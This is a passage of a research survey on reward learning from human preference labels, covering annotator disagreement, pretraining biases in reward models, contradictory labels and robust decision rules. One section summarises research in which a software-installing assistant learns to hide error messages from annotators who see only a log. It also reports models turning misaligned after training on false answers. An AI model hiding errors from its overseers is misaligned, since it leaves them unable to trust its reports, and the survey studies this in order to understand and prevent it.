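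The common practice of keeping only the majority label hides even the 60%. In either situation, a panel of five would choose the short answer 68% of the time and the long one 32%. The dataset then contains one label per pair, and a developer can't tell a narrow vote from a unanimous one.

### How to tell noise from stable disagreement

Repeat labels separate the first two situations. If $D_{\text{different}}$ is the chance that two people give different answers and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one person does so when asked twice, Saravanan and colleagues show that

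$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where τ is the variance between people's average answers, with one response coded as +1 and the other as −1. In the three situations, τ is 0, 0.96 and 0.16. Even a small test can distinguish extreme cases. If ten people answer the same question twice, all ten will repeat themselves in the second situation, but the chance of this in the first is only about 0.1%.

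Real annotators fall between these extremes. In the kidney study, people reversed 6% to 20% of their answers. If two people disagreed 48% of the time and each reversed 20% of their own answers, τ would be 0.56, so much of the disagreement would be stable. The formula assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgement, so someone who remembers and repeats their first answer will seem to have a firmer preference than they do. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that a stable difference may also come from how people read the instructions.

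More annotators per item give a better estimate of how opinions split. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They removed 19 people for low-quality work, such as suspiciously fast answers, leaving 104 ratings per conversation. Most annotation projects collect three to five. The margin of error on an even split is about 10 percentage points with 104 ratings, compared with more than 40 with five.

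But using a large panel isn't enough to show why annotators split. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study in which annotators judged whether one sentence implies another. Their disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings, and the paper says that noise alone can't account for it. The persistence does rule out a few accidental errors as the cause, but the annotators could still all be unsure of the answer, since a 60/40 split also persists in the first situation above.

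Researchers can learn more by checking whether anything about the annotators predicts their answers. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported privileges for the country's Bumiputera groups and 48% supported equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. The groups would not have differed so much if everyone had been answering at random.

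The same check gave weaker results in DICES. Aroyo and colleagues found that some demographic characteristics influenced safety judgements more than others. Ethnic groups also differed in how much their members agreed with one another, but the ranking depended on the measure. Agreement was highest among Latino raters on one measure and among white raters on two others. The researchers said they still needed better ways to separate sincere beliefs from mistakes and poor task design.

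How much cultures differ also depends on the subject. PRISM, the 2024 dataset that supplied many of the contradictory ratings in the previous section, has participants from 75 countries. Chua and colleagues cite it as evidence that preferences vary with the person and the context. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of eight countries in which views on sexually explicit language varied widely, while people in all eight saw support for mass murder as very harmful. A dataset can therefore have reliable labels for one kind of harm and contested labels for another.

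Features of the items can help too. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. Researchers could look for systematic variation in MultiPref, where annotators judged about 225 pairs each, by checking whether those who chose the shorter answer to one prompt usually did so on others. A consistent pattern would be much better evidence of a real preference than a difference in length between two responses.

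### When people would accept either answer

A forced choice can make people seem divided when they would have been happy with either response. Chua and colleagues tested this with 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three participants read three AI-written responses and marked each one as acceptable or not, so they could accept all of them or none.

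For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses each had the approval of two or more participants. The researchers call the extra responses a hidden consensus, because a method that keeps only the top response would discard them. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence. Both 1957 and 1963 can be acceptable answers, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and formed Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore in 1963.

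The 79% is weak evidence that people were applying different cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority approval. Their written reasons are more informative. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a response with practical advice. Two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, because it offered realistic options.

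Chua and colleagues also report that keeping only the winner changes which response looks most popular. Responses labelled A won 57 prompts and those labelled B won 36, although participants accepted B slightly more often overall (220 times against 212). However, 44 prompts had no single winner, so A's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties. The researchers also didn't train a reward model. A reward model can give two responses high scores, and the second disappears only if the final system always gives the highest-scoring response.

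### Experts with different standards

Replacing ordinary annotators with experts doesn't necessarily produce agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales and discussing their differences. They then scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

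The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the quality being rated, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. Annotators disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about those on attention-deficit disorder.

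The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a response made the chatbot's limits clear. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 96% of those that psychiatrist A gave a 4. In an interview afterwards, C said they gave high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

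The interviews showed broader differences. A looked first for anything that could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold response could fail by driving them away. C wanted responses to take account of culture and of how little information a chatbot has about its user. Jafari and colleagues conclude that an average of the three scores does not represent any one psychiatrist's judgement.

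Wu's experiment showed that people can invent reasons for their choices afterwards, but C's scores fit the stated rule too closely for that to be the whole explanation. The study doesn't include repeat ratings, so nobody knows how much of the remaining disagreement was noise. The paper describes the harm scales in two opposite ways, first with 5 as the best score and later with high scores meaning more harm, so it's hard to tell whether C, who gave the highest harm scores, thought the responses were the most dangerous or the least.

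A difference in strictness, like a change in one person's mood, doesn't necessarily change any preference labels. C gave nearly the same score for limits every time, so those scores contain almost no information about which of two responses C would choose. The comparisons used to train a reward model might therefore conflict less than the low agreement suggests.

### Keeping disagreement or resolving it

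Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that developers should preserve legitimate disagreement for its own sake, whether or not it improves a model's performance. Their short position paper reviews earlier work and, unlike the Malaysian and psychiatric studies, reports no new experiments. They recommend sampling annotators, as in a survey, to reflect the population the system will serve, and publishing each person's labels. If a system must give a single answer, it could record the opposing views alongside that answer, as courts publish dissenting opinions.

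Their argument depends on separating legitimate disagreement from error, which they admit is still difficult. They cite Zhang and colleagues as evidence that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of disagreements in the two datasets. But that figure seems to come from the category for faults in the responses, which doesn't measure how often annotators made mistakes.

Others think developers should often resolve disagreement with better instructions. Röttger and colleagues tested this by splitting 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and having everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group, asked whether they personally felt each post was hateful, had low agreement, with a kappa of 0.20. The second group received detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The third got only a short definition of hate speech and did no better than the first, at 0.15. Detailed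 guidelines can therefore remove much of the disagreement that looks like a clash of values.

The guidelines told all the annotators to apply one particular standard, so they didn't reveal what the annotators already believed. Röttger and colleagues think this is right for a company that needs to enforce a content policy, and point out that written rules let outsiders see and challenge the standard. But the same guidelines would remove the information a developer needs to learn what people believe. The researchers mainly object to datasets whose creators never decide whether they want to enforce a standard or learn what people believe.

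High agreement can also come from a bad rule. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount a project that classified television programmes by how violent they were. Its designers focused so much on agreement that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as a crime drama, *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll would resolve disagreements about observable facts, such as how often a name appears in a document, and preserve those that depend on people's experiences and beliefs. They still recommend training, short sessions and pilot studies for subjective tasks, because annotators make mistakes on those too.

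The psychiatrists' dispute is a hard case for both sides. One sentence in the guidelines could settle whether a response must say that it comes from an AI, and agreement would probably rise sharply. Jafari and colleagues object that this would make one expert abandon a defensible professional standard. They suggest asking experts to declare their approach before they start and sending the most contested cases to a person for review. But a chatbot must either include the reminder or leave it out, so somebody still has to choose. Developers make that choice openly if they write it into the guidelines, whereas if they average the scores, it depends on which three psychiatrists they happened to hire.

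Expert review can change the goal in the same way. In DICES, the label from Google's safety experts differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. On 30%, the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and on 4% it was the reverse. Using the expert labels would therefore make a system stricter. Developers may want that, since experts can recognise dangers that other people miss, but the difference alone doesn't show that the crowd was wrong.

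Keeping every disagreement causes much the same problem as allowing unlimited errors. If each annotator's labels count as a separate and equally valid viewpoint, one person's labels can't count against another person's goal. The learner then can't use one annotator's answers to correct another's mistakes, and has little idea what a new user will want. It needs an assumption about which people share a goal. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) bases this assumption on annotators' backgrounds, preserving systematic differences between groups while filtering out noisy labels. On synthetic data, where the researchers knew the correct labels, the method recovered them better than standard ways of combining votes. But in a real dataset, someone whose views are unusual for their group could look just like a careless annotator.

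## What the pretrained model adds when labels leave the goal open

Where labels are missing or conflict, a reward model's scores depend on its inductive bias. Part of this bias comes from pretraining, the stage in which the language model learned to predict huge amounts of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of pretrained model affects the scores and tested whether more labels remove the difference.

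### Scoring every one-word answer

The study compares reward models built on Llama, Meta's family of language models, with others built on Google's Gemma. Its method, exhaustive token search, takes a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scores every token (a word or word fragment) in the model's vocabulary as an answer. The search therefore always finds the highest-scoring one-token answer.

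In earlier work with this method, the researchers had found that a reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while one built on Llama gave them to variations of "Freedom". The difference was odd because the same developer had trained both models on the same labels.

To test whether this was part of a wider pattern, the researchers used word lists that psychologists had compiled to measure values in text. One list contains agency words, which concern individual goals ("success", "ability", "freedom"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "family", "friends"). They ranked the words by the scores that ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, gave them on 54 versions of the question. Half the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

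As answers to "the best thing", agency words ranked higher in the Llama-based models and communion words in the Gemma-based ones. For "the worst thing", both differences reversed. The reversal matters because a reward model might give "freedom" a high score as an answer to anything, which would reveal little about values. On a second word list, covering moral concerns, only some of the differences reversed. Care words reversed as expected, but words about authority, loyalty and sanctity showed the same difference between the two families for both questions.

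The agency and communion differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens in both model families. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Several of the ten models share a developer or training data, so they are not ten independent tests.

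### Tracing the difference to the language models

If the reward models inherited this difference, the language models they started from should show it too. Christian and colleagues measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to each word as an answer to the same questions. Llama ranked agency words higher for the best thing, Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern again reversed for the worst thing. The difference appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions. Meta and Google had used human feedback on the tuned versions, which could have explained the difference there, but the pretrained-only versions had received no such feedback.

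The researchers also treated the gap between the two language models as a reward function. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model ideally produces a new model in which

$$P_{\text{new}}(y) \propto P_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and β sets how strongly the reward counts. Solving for r shows that the reward is proportional to the logarithm of P<sub>new</sub>/P<sub>start</sub>, plus a constant. Direct preference optimisation relies on the same relation. With Gemma as the start and Llama as the result, the formula gives the reward function that would have turned one into the other.

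The raw log ratio can be large even for tokens that neither model would ever produce. If Llama gives a nonsense token a probability of one in a billion and Gemma gives it one in a trillion, the log ratio is 6.9. The researchers therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. A word with a probability of 40% in Llama and 5% in Gemma then scores about 0.47, while the nonsense token scores almost zero. To test this measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure recovered all ten.

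"Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens, so it most distinguished Llama. "Love" came second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### The same labels with different starting models

Reward models released by other developers differ in many ways besides their starting point. For a controlled comparison, Christian and colleagues trained their own from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the same labels, training settings and Bradley-Terry penalty for both models in each pair. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps and repeated the token search.

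During training on about 77,000 labels from the public Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved copies. Word scores changed as one would expect if the labels were making the models more alike. In the Gemma-based model, the score for "choice" rose and the score for "neighbors" fell, while in the Llama-based model, "families" rose and "decision" fell. But the rankings settled about a third of the way through training, and the remaining gap persisted to the end.

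| Starting models compared | Labels | Gap at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Smaller, but still there |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely closed |
| Qwen and Llama | 106,000 | Still there |
| Llama and Gemma, different training method | Over 630,000 | Large |

The researchers used a second dataset, Unified Feedback, to vary the number of labels from 13,000 to 106,000. More labels narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, and about 100,000 removed most of it. However, the reward model based on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its preference did not weaken during training on the Skywork labels. The experiment used at most an eighth of the roughly 850,000 labels in Unified Feedback, and the full set might have closed the gap with Qwen too.

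The last row of the table describes reward models that another team trained on 632,000 labels and then on the Skywork ones. That team used a regulariser, an extra training term that kept the network able to generate text as the original language model did. This term could easily preserve the original model's tendencies too. No comparison without the regulariser exists at this scale, so we can't conclude from the large gap that 630,000 labels are too few in ordinary training.

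The starting model's effect can also persist after training on far more labels, when measured by accuracy instead of values. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from different starting points on the same 26 million preference pairs. Across seven benchmarks, the model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.8% and the one built on Qwen3 8B averaged 79.3%. Some of this difference probably reflects ability, since a weaker language model may miss errors that a stronger one catches.

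### How much one-word answers reveal

People rarely ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever in one word. A reward model could score "freedom" above "love" on that prompt and still rank two full answers about a family dispute in the same order as any other reward model. Christian and colleagues cite earlier searches for high-scoring answers of two and nine tokens, which gave similar results, but those answers are still much shorter than an ordinary response. They also did not train a chatbot with their reward models to see whether its advice changed.

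Their results show the risk of reading too much into single tokens. By the end of training on the Skywork labels, the highest-scoring tokens were "groot" and "LOVE" in the Llama-based model and "ERCHANTABILITY" in the Qwen-based one. The last is apparently a piece of "merchantability" from software licences, and its high score is not evidence that Qwen values merchantability. The median rank of a whole word list is a steadier measure, but the Llama-based model's high score for "LOVE" shows that the median can hide extreme scores, and reinforcement learning pushes a model towards the highest-scoring outputs.

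The trained models were also small, with two to three billion parameters, and the researchers tracked only agency and communion during training. They trained only a limited set of added weights, so training the whole network might move a model further from its starting point. The larger released reward models, with up to 27 billion parameters, show the same difference between families, so the effect is probably not limited to small models.

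### What opposite labels leave behind

In these experiments, the labels mostly left a question open because they had little to do with it, but labels can also leave one open by contradicting one another. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that in their initial experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn spurious correlations, such as scoring by text format alone. They give no figures and call the finding under-studied, so it is more an observation by experienced developers than an experimental result.

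Suppose half the annotators always prefer candid answers and half always prefer flattering ones, and answers with bullet points win 52% of comparisons against answers without them. Over all the labels, candour wins exactly half the time, so the Bradley-Terry model gives it no reward. Bullet points get a reward of ln(52/48), or 0.08. That is tiny, but nothing else earns a reward, so a system trained to maximise reward will use bullet points everywhere.

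*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes features that predict labels without tracking quality, and length is the usual example. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), training can greatly amplify a slight preference for longer answers in the labels, but removing that preference has drawbacks too. The paper cites a study in which two corrections for length lowered a reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

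Cleaner labels reduce the reliance on format. One benchmark includes hard cases in which the worse answer has the better style. An earlier reward model picked the better answer in 49% of these cases, no better than chance, while the new one picked it in 87%. Both are built on Llama 3.1 8B, but they differ in the amount of data as well as its quality, so we can't credit the improvement to removing contradictions alone.

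The cleaning method also relies on pretrained models. The developers trained one reward model on labels that people had verified, then kept a new label only if it agreed with that model and with either a second reward model or a group of language models acting as judges. They also tried reversing some of the rejected labels, which raised the benchmark average from 85.8% to 88.6%, so many of those labels were probably wrong, at least by the benchmarks' standards. But all the models in the filter began as pretrained language models, and where people legitimately differ, a tendency those models share could make a minority's labels look like errors. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may not fully capture minority preferences and that bias in the filtering is unavoidable.

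### Contradictory answers without a pretrained model

How a network handles contradictions also depends on tendencies unrelated to pretraining. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability.

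When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59% of the probability. Smaller models showed no preference for it. When every error followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got 49%, after adjusting for length. So training slightly favoured correct solutions over random errors, but not over errors that followed a consistent rule. The same distinction applies to annotators' slips and shared biases, although these models were learning to write solutions, while reward models learn from comparisons.

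The usual test, which compares the correct solution with one wrong solution, gave a much higher figure of 87%. A model can spread its probability over a dozen wrong answers, so each one is less likely than the correct answer even if together they are just as likely. Krestnikov avoided this problem by adding up the probabilities of all the wrong answers.

Krestnikov designed two experiments to confirm that simplicity explains the 59%, and neither did. The idea was that one correct method takes less space to describe than thousands of unrelated errors. In one experiment, making the false rule more complicated gave the correct answer no advantage. One consistent false rule did get only 44% of the probability, less than the truth, for reasons he could not identify. Even a clear preference for simplicity would not have settled which goal a person has, because Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate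 explanations are simple too.

### Contradicting what the model already learned

Pretrained models already contain information that bears on a contradiction, unless researchers exclude it. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, excluded it by inventing people with made-up names, universities and employers. They gave 1,000 of these people two biographies each that disagreed about one fact. Niels Cavalli, for instance, attended a different university in each. They then continued pretraining four language models on the biographies.

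| Model | Average probability of the first fact | Average probability of the second fact | People for whom each fact came first at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 43% | 41% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40% | 40% | 69% |
| OPT 2.7B | 34% | 35% | 65% |
| Qwen3 4B | 37% | 37% | 66% |

The last column comes from asking about each person in five wordings. For about half to two thirds of the people, changing the wording changed the model's answer. Both facts were still in the network, and the prompt determined which one the model gave. Individual splits may have been uneven despite the near-equal averages, since strong leanings in opposite directions would cancel out.

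Pham and colleagues could also switch the answer from one fact to the other by amplifying selected parts of the network. This worked in 84% to 99% of cases for the invented people but only 48% to 78% for real people and events. Pretraining had already exposed the models to the real ones, in uncontrolled amounts. A language model can keep two answers because it outputs probabilities. An ordinary reward model outputs one score per response, so its output could not show two conflicting goals even if its network retained both.

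Training can also contradict something that the model already represents firmly. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to harmless questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer is Madrid, and an extremely wrong one is that it is floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

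They then asked each trained model unrelated questions and counted the misaligned answers, including harmful and deceptive ones. The share was 4% after training on mildly wrong mathematics and over 60% after training on the most wrong mathematics, with little loss of general ability. The trained models gave wrong answers when they wrote freely, but in multiple-choice questions they still assigned more probability to the true answer than to the false ones.

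Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think that this mismatch between what a model writes and what it still represents as true causes the misalignment. Wrongness alone could also explain the mathematics result, since the answers that conflicted most with the model's knowledge were also the most absurd. A second experiment is more informative because it kept the false claim the same. For each of 12 facts, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, the researchers produced one set of training answers by instructing a model to answer falsely and another by describing a world in which the false claim was true. Training on the second set left the original fact more weakly represented in the network and caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. The two sets still differed in wording, so belief may not be the only cause.

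Neither experiment used preference labels. The models learned by imitating answers that were nearly all wrong, whereas a preference dataset usually mixes wrong labels with right ones. Still, the results give developers a reason not to assume that bad feedback on one topic will affect only that topic. Developers would also have trouble spotting such data by its content. A safety filter that caught most of the openly harmful training data flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset.

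### Shared assumptions or unexamined choices

Pretraining may already supply the shared human assumptions that Armstrong thought a learner would need. The reward models in the token search agreed on far more than they disagreed about. People value love, compassion, freedom and opportunity, but nothing would have led a network without pretraining to score any of them above a random string of characters. Pretraining may also explain why reward models need so few labels. In a preliminary version of their work, Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model on only about 290,000 curated labels, and it outperformed the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters. Annotators can't compare everything, so developers want a learner to fill the gaps with ordinary human judgement.

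People don't agree on how to rank freedom against love, but the reward models ranked them anyway. The ranking depended on which company's language model the developers had picked, probably for its price or performance. Annotators would seldom have had a chance to object to it. In Liu, Zeng and colleagues' data, 73% of prompts ask for information or help with code, where questions of independence and family ties hardly arise. Two reward models could get the same score on such prompts and still steer a chatbot towards different advice for a teenager who wants to leave home.

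A bias learned from human writing is arguably better than most alternatives, which is a good reason to use pretrained models but doesn't justify choosing between them without scrutiny. Christian and colleagues conclude that picking a starting model is a choice of values as much as of performance. The evidence supports this for one-word answers, but how much it matters in real conversations is still unknown.

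### An experiment to tell them apart

Both accounts predict that the starting model will influence scores on questions the labels don't cover. They differ on whether those scores will also depend on who supplied the labels. If pretraining provides an understanding of people, a reward model should be able to infer from someone's everyday preferences what they would want in a new situation. If pretraining mainly provides fixed values, the scores should stay much the same whoever the annotators are.

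Researchers could recruit two groups, one that mostly favours advice stressing independence and one that mostly favours advice stressing family. Both groups would label the same pairs of full responses, including some that involve these values only indirectly, such as holiday or career plans. The researchers would hold back all labels on direct conflicts between independence and family, train a separate reward model for each group from each starting model, and test the reward models on those conflicts.

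| Starting model | Group labelling the data | Prediction if pretraining helps infer what people want | Prediction if it supplies fixed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Favours independence | Independence | Independence |
| Llama | Favours family | Family | Independence |
| Gemma | Favours independence | Independence | Family |
| Gemma | Favours family | Family | Family |

The results in the second and third rows would settle the question. Each condition would need several training runs. The groups' everyday labels would also have to differ enough for a careful human reader to predict the held-back answers. Otherwise, a failure would show only that the labels contained too little information. To separate the effect of pretraining from the other differences between Llama and Gemma, the researchers could also pretrain two copies of one network on different selections of text.

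Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, provide a partial template for the proposed experiment. They trained chatbots using every combination of two starting models, two feedback datasets and two training methods, then measured how the chatbots balanced honesty against kindness when, for example, commenting on a friend's bad cake. The starting model had a more lasting effect than the dataset or the method. But in the runs that used a reward model, the same one, which was also among the six Llama-based reward models in the token search, scored the responses for both datasets, so the datasets' own labels had less chance to affect the results. The proposed experiment would avoid this by training a new reward model on each group's labels.

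The same design could test what happens when labels directly contradict each other. The researchers would add the held-back labels, pool the two groups in equal numbers and train once more from each starting model. If the scores followed bullet points or length, they would confirm the Skywork observation with figures. If the Llama-based model scored independence higher and the Gemma-based model scored family higher, the choice of starting model would have determined which of two equal groups' preferences the scores matched.

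## Acting when many reward functions remain possible

A system can act without committing to one reward function. It can keep every candidate that fits the feedback and look for an action that would be tolerable under all of them. Such an action is hard to find when opposite actions are best under different candidates, which can happen even if annotators never contradict themselves or one another.

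### An annotator who sees only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied annotators who see only part of what a system did. In one example, the system can take action a, b or c. The annotator can recognise b, but a and c leave the same trace. Suppose the annotator thinks a and c are equally likely whenever this trace appears, and judges the trace by the average of their rewards. The annotator's choices then follow the Bradley-Terry model, with that average as the trace's reward.

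If the true rewards are −1 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c, the trace is worth 0 on average, the same as b, so the annotator picks the trace half the time and b half the time. Rewards of 4, 0 and −4 produce the same even split, because the trace is again worth 0 on average. But a system that learned this second set would choose a, the worst action under the true rewards, instead of c, the best.

More labels of this kind can't distinguish the two reward functions, because both predict exactly 50%. So does any function that adds some amount to a's true reward and subtracts the same amount from c's. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons can't rule out any change to the rewards that averages out to zero, given the annotator's beliefs, for everything the annotator could see. They call these changes the ambiguity.

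The proof assumes that the learner knows exactly what the annotator believes, but standard training ignores those beliefs and treats the trace as if it showed everything. Lang and colleagues illustrate the danger with an assistant that installs software while the annotator reads only a log. The assistant learns to hide error messages if annotators are too trusting when the log shows no error, and to fill the log with detail they would rather not read if they are too suspicious of a short one.

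In simulations of four such situations, standard training never found the best action, while a learner that took the annotator's beliefs into account found it in three. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so the labels couldn't rule out a high reward for suppressing them. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted ambiguity there too.

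Correcting for beliefs can even make things worse. If the true rewards for a, b and c are 0, 1 and 0, standard training gives a and c the same low reward and correctly chooses b. A learner that corrects for beliefs could just as well infer rewards of 3, 1 and −3, which fit the same labels, and choose a.

### Choosing what does least badly

Lazzati and Metelli propose a rule for acting under this kind of ambiguity. It starts from the feasible set, R, the reward functions that fit all the feedback. The developers also specify what they will use the result for, in the form of a loss L(r, x), the cost of choosing x if r is the true reward function. When the system has to choose an action, the loss is its regret. The rule selects the choice with the smallest worst-case loss:

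$$x^* = \arg\min_{x}\, \max_{r \in R}\, L(r,x).$$

In the three-action example, adding a constant to all the rewards changes nothing, so we can set b's reward to 0. The feasible set then contains every function in which c's reward is the negative of a's. Suppose all rewards lie between −4 and 4.

| Choice | Regret if rewards are −1, 0, 1 | Regret if rewards are 4, 0, −4 | Worst regret in the feasible set |
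|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Always b | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Always c | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Toss a coin between a and c | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The rule avoids committing to a or c. It compares options by their average losses, so it ranks the coin toss equal to b, though a developer might well prefer b because its reward is certain. The rule also gives a worst-case regret of 4, which developers can use as a measure of how much they don't know.

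Even when the remaining reward functions disagree about the best action, choosing the wrong one can lose little reward. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, two reward functions fit the feedback. One gives three actions rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The other gives them 1 − Δ, 1 and 0, where Δ is small. If Δ is 0.1, always taking the first action loses at most 0.1. Lazzati and Metelli recommend mixing the first two actions equally, but that would lose 0.5 under the first function. The mixture of those actions with the smallest worst-case loss takes the second only about 9% of the time.

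### An algorithm for one kind of question

No single algorithm applies the rule to every use. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how strongly a person prefers one way of behaving, or policy, to another. It first estimates from recorded behaviour how often each policy leads to each situation. It then searches the feasible set for the reward functions that give the largest difference between the two policies, M, and the smallest, m. The search alternates between changing the rewards to raise or lower the difference and increasing the penalty for any feedback the rewards violate.

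The algorithm outputs the midpoint, (M + m)/2, which can be wrong by at most half the range, (M − m)/2. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the algorithm's error exceeds the smallest possible worst-case error by no more than a chosen margin. The data and computation the algorithm needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

The experiment simulated a person, Alice, who values three objects on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm had to estimate how much more she would value always steering right than always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. As feedback, the algorithm received one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of single trips. The feasible differences ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so it returned the midpoint, 0.20, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set could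 have produced an error of 1.64.

The actual error was only 0.19, but the range includes zero, so the feedback didn't even establish which policy Alice preferred. The task was also easy for the algorithm, which had exact information about the policies and the road and received only correct feedback.

### Too few candidates or too many

The rule works only if at least one reward function fits the feedback. When majority preferences form a cycle, no rewards reproduce the vote shares under the Bradley-Terry model, so the feasible set is empty and there is no worst case to minimise.

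Rob-ReL treats a label as meaning "at least as good", so only equal rewards fit a single annotator's cycle. The rule would then rate A and B as equally good, with a worst-case error of zero, although the annotator said that A was better. The theorem excludes this case by requiring some reward function that satisfies every piece of feedback by a positive margin. No reward function does this for a cycle, because the three gaps must add up to zero and so cannot all be positive. The condition also excludes a demonstration that the learner assumes to be perfect, because it would have to be strictly better than the best possible behaviour. The guarantee therefore applies to demonstrations only if the learner allows for some error in them.

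The rule can be applied again if the learner allows for wrong labels. If it allows one in the cycle, the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB all fit. If responses are worth 2, 1 and 0 in order of rank, a learner following the rule gives each response a third of the time, with a worst-case regret of 1. This is the same mixture as the Nash equilibrium for a cycle with equal majorities. Allowing two wrong labels admits all six rankings, but the mixture and the worst-case regret stay the same.

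The rule gives little guidance without useful feedback. If there are 1,000 responses and each could be worth anything from 0 to 1, the safest choice is to pick at random, which could still lose 99.9% of the possible reward. A learner that knows nothing about a person's planner is in this position. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that if rewards also have no upper limit, the worst-case loss is infinite whatever the system does. Even the three-action example needed a limit of 4, which didn't come from the labels.

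### The cost of caution

Suppose the developers learn that a is at most 1 better than b. The rule now chooses c 60% of the time and b the rest, for a worst-case regret of 1.6. Under the true rewards of −1, 0 and 1, this loses 0.4 on average compared with always choosing c.

The system can instead minimise the average loss over the feasible set, which Lazzati and Metelli show is equivalent to maximising the average of the reward functions. If every value of a's reward from −4 to 1 is equally likely, the average reward is −1.5 for a and 1.5 for c, so the system always chooses c. This choice loses nothing under the true rewards, but its worst-case regret is 2. Scoring responses by a low quantile of their possible rewards is a compromise between the two approaches and, like averaging, requires probabilities for those rewards.

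Those probabilities are another assumption. Lazzati and Metelli prove that even making all rewards within fixed limits equally likely can make some expert behaviour more likely than other behaviour before anyone has seen a demonstration. They designed averages that treat all behaviour equally. For an expert assumed to be perfect, the resulting reward function gives 1 for whatever the expert did in each situation and 0 for anything else. Armstrong and Mindermann paired the same reward function with a greedy planner. It is a sensible default if the expert is perfect, but otherwise it would teach a system to repeat the expert's mistakes.

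### Perfect labels that don't identify the best action

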